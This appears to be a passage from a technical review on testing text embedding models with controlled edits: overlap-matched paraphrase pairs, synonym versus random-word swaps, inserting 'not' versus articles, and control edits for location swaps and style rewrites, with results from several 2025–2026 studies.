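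A larger experiment was less favourable to embeddings. In *Computation Over Geometry*, Deng (2026) tested 19 embedding models on 900 English pairs from PAWS-X, a multilingual version of PAWS, with word overlap matched between paraphrases and non-paraphrases. Most of the models had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.65, and the best reached 0.70. Cross-encoders read both texts together, which helps only if the model has learned to compare them in the right way. Three from the BGE family scored 0.89 to 0.94, while three others, trained to rank search results, scored 0.55 to 0.64.

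Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the kinds of difference in meaning they tested. PAWS pairs mostly differ in who did what to whom, which embedding models are known to handle poorly. On Quora questions with matched overlap, three ordinary embedding models in Deng's experiments scored 0.81 to 0.83, close to Frias's best overall result. Matching the overlap removes one source of error, but the result still applies only to the kind of edit tested.

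For places, the four cells would combine the same city or a different one with similar or different words. A location swap fills only the cell with a different city in similar words. The control edit in the paired test adds the cell with the same city in similar words, so the two tests correct opposite errors in the same way.

### Synonyms against random words

Some researchers compare two edits of equal size that differ only in how much they should affect the meaning. Qureshi, Rice and Wolpert (2026), in *Distance-to-Distance Ratio*, took 500 excerpts from two books, averaging 46 words, and replaced one, two or three words in each, once with synonyms and once with random words. Similarity to the original should fall further with random words.

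The two sets of cosines hardly differed when the embedding was the average of an LLM's token vectors. After one replacement, the Earth Mover's Distance between them, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to become the other, was about 0.00006. Their averages can't differ by more than that. The result was much the same with two and three replacements.

That is striking because the random words often ruined the sentence. In one excerpt, police treasure "than relations" with business instead of "good relations", yet the cosine barely differed between this and the synonym version. The synonym, "right", doesn't fit the context either. Chiang and Lee found that automatic synonyms often have the wrong sense, so the synonym edits may be more like the random ones than they sound. One word in 46 also has little weight in an average.

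Qureshi and colleagues use the comparison to promote their own measure, which divides the largest change in any input word vector by the largest change in any output vector. This measure clearly separated the two kinds of edit. They don't report a paired test on the cosines, which could reveal a small but consistent difference even when the two distributions overlap almost completely.

Other models do distinguish synonym replacements from random ones. *Heterogeneity in Entity Matching* (2025) tested systems that decide whether two records, such as shop listings, describe the same product. Accuracy fell with both kinds of replacement, but for most systems it fell less with synonyms. The exception was DeepMatcher, which gives each word the same vector in every context and did about equally badly with both. These systems had learned to match records from labelled examples, so their success doesn't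 show that a general-purpose embedding compared by cosine would do as well.

Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, made the two edits even more alike by inserting either an article, such as "the", or the word "not" at random positions in a sentence. They compared each edited sentence with the original, then measured the overlap between the two distributions of cosines on a scale from 0 (completely separate) to 1 (identical). The table gives the overlap for sentences from web pages.

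| Model | Dutch, short | Dutch, all lengths | English, short | English, all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroNLP (trained on Dutch) | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| LaBSE | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Weighted word counts | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| MPNet | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

For the first three models, the overlap was greater when the data included longer sentences, which fits the idea that unchanged words dilute the effect of an edit. The MPNet row is suspicious because some of its cosines were close to −1, meaning that one extra word almost reversed the embedding's direction. Keuren and colleagues attribute this to the model's sensitivity to word position, but a fault in the setup seems at least as likely, since the MPNet model that Truong and colleagues started from gave even opposite claims a high similarity.

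The overlap also doesn't measure direction. On one set of short Dutch phrases, the fastText model rated sentences with "not" as more similar to the original than sentences with an extra article, the reverse of the correct order. A model that consistently made this mistake would have an overlap near 0 and look excellent, but the error would be visible in the average of d, which would be negative.

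### Simple swaps as a first check

The main argument for simple swaps is that they take little effort. Keuren and colleagues' method needs no human labels and works in any language where inserting a word can negate a sentence. Frias recommends that developers add small sets of matched pairs to their routine software tests, including pairs that state opposite decisions in nearly the same wording and pairs that agree in completely different words. These pairs can reveal a serious failure before anyone runs a larger study.

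Yang and colleagues' objection also matters less when an edit barely changes the similarity score, because their controls help to explain changes in the output. The 2022 location swap barely changed the score, and a control edit wouldn't have made its high location score correct.

An unchanged score can still be misleading if two effects cancel. Suppose both texts describe a flood in Lyon, and text B also mentions an earlier one in Porto. Changing Lyon to Porto in text A removes one shared word but adds another, so the new match may offset some of the drop in score. Choosing a town that neither text mentions prevents this and takes no extra work.

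When the score does fall, the controls are worth running. A swap on 100 pairs takes 200 scores, and three control edits per pair bring the total to 500, which takes very little compute with an embedding model. Most of the effort is in having people check that the controls preserve the meaning.

A simpler control can lead to the wrong conclusion. Yang and colleagues also tried adding the same irrelevant sentence to every text, which requires no checking. Colourful language flipped the smaller Llama model's answers about managing at home 26 percentage points more often than this fixed sentence did, but only 17 points more often than the matched paraphrases did. For the larger model, the difference was 10 points with the fixed sentence and 2 with the paraphrases, and only the first was statistically significant. The added sentence changed far fewer tokens than the colourful rewriting did, so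 much of the apparent effect of style was probably due to the size of the edit.
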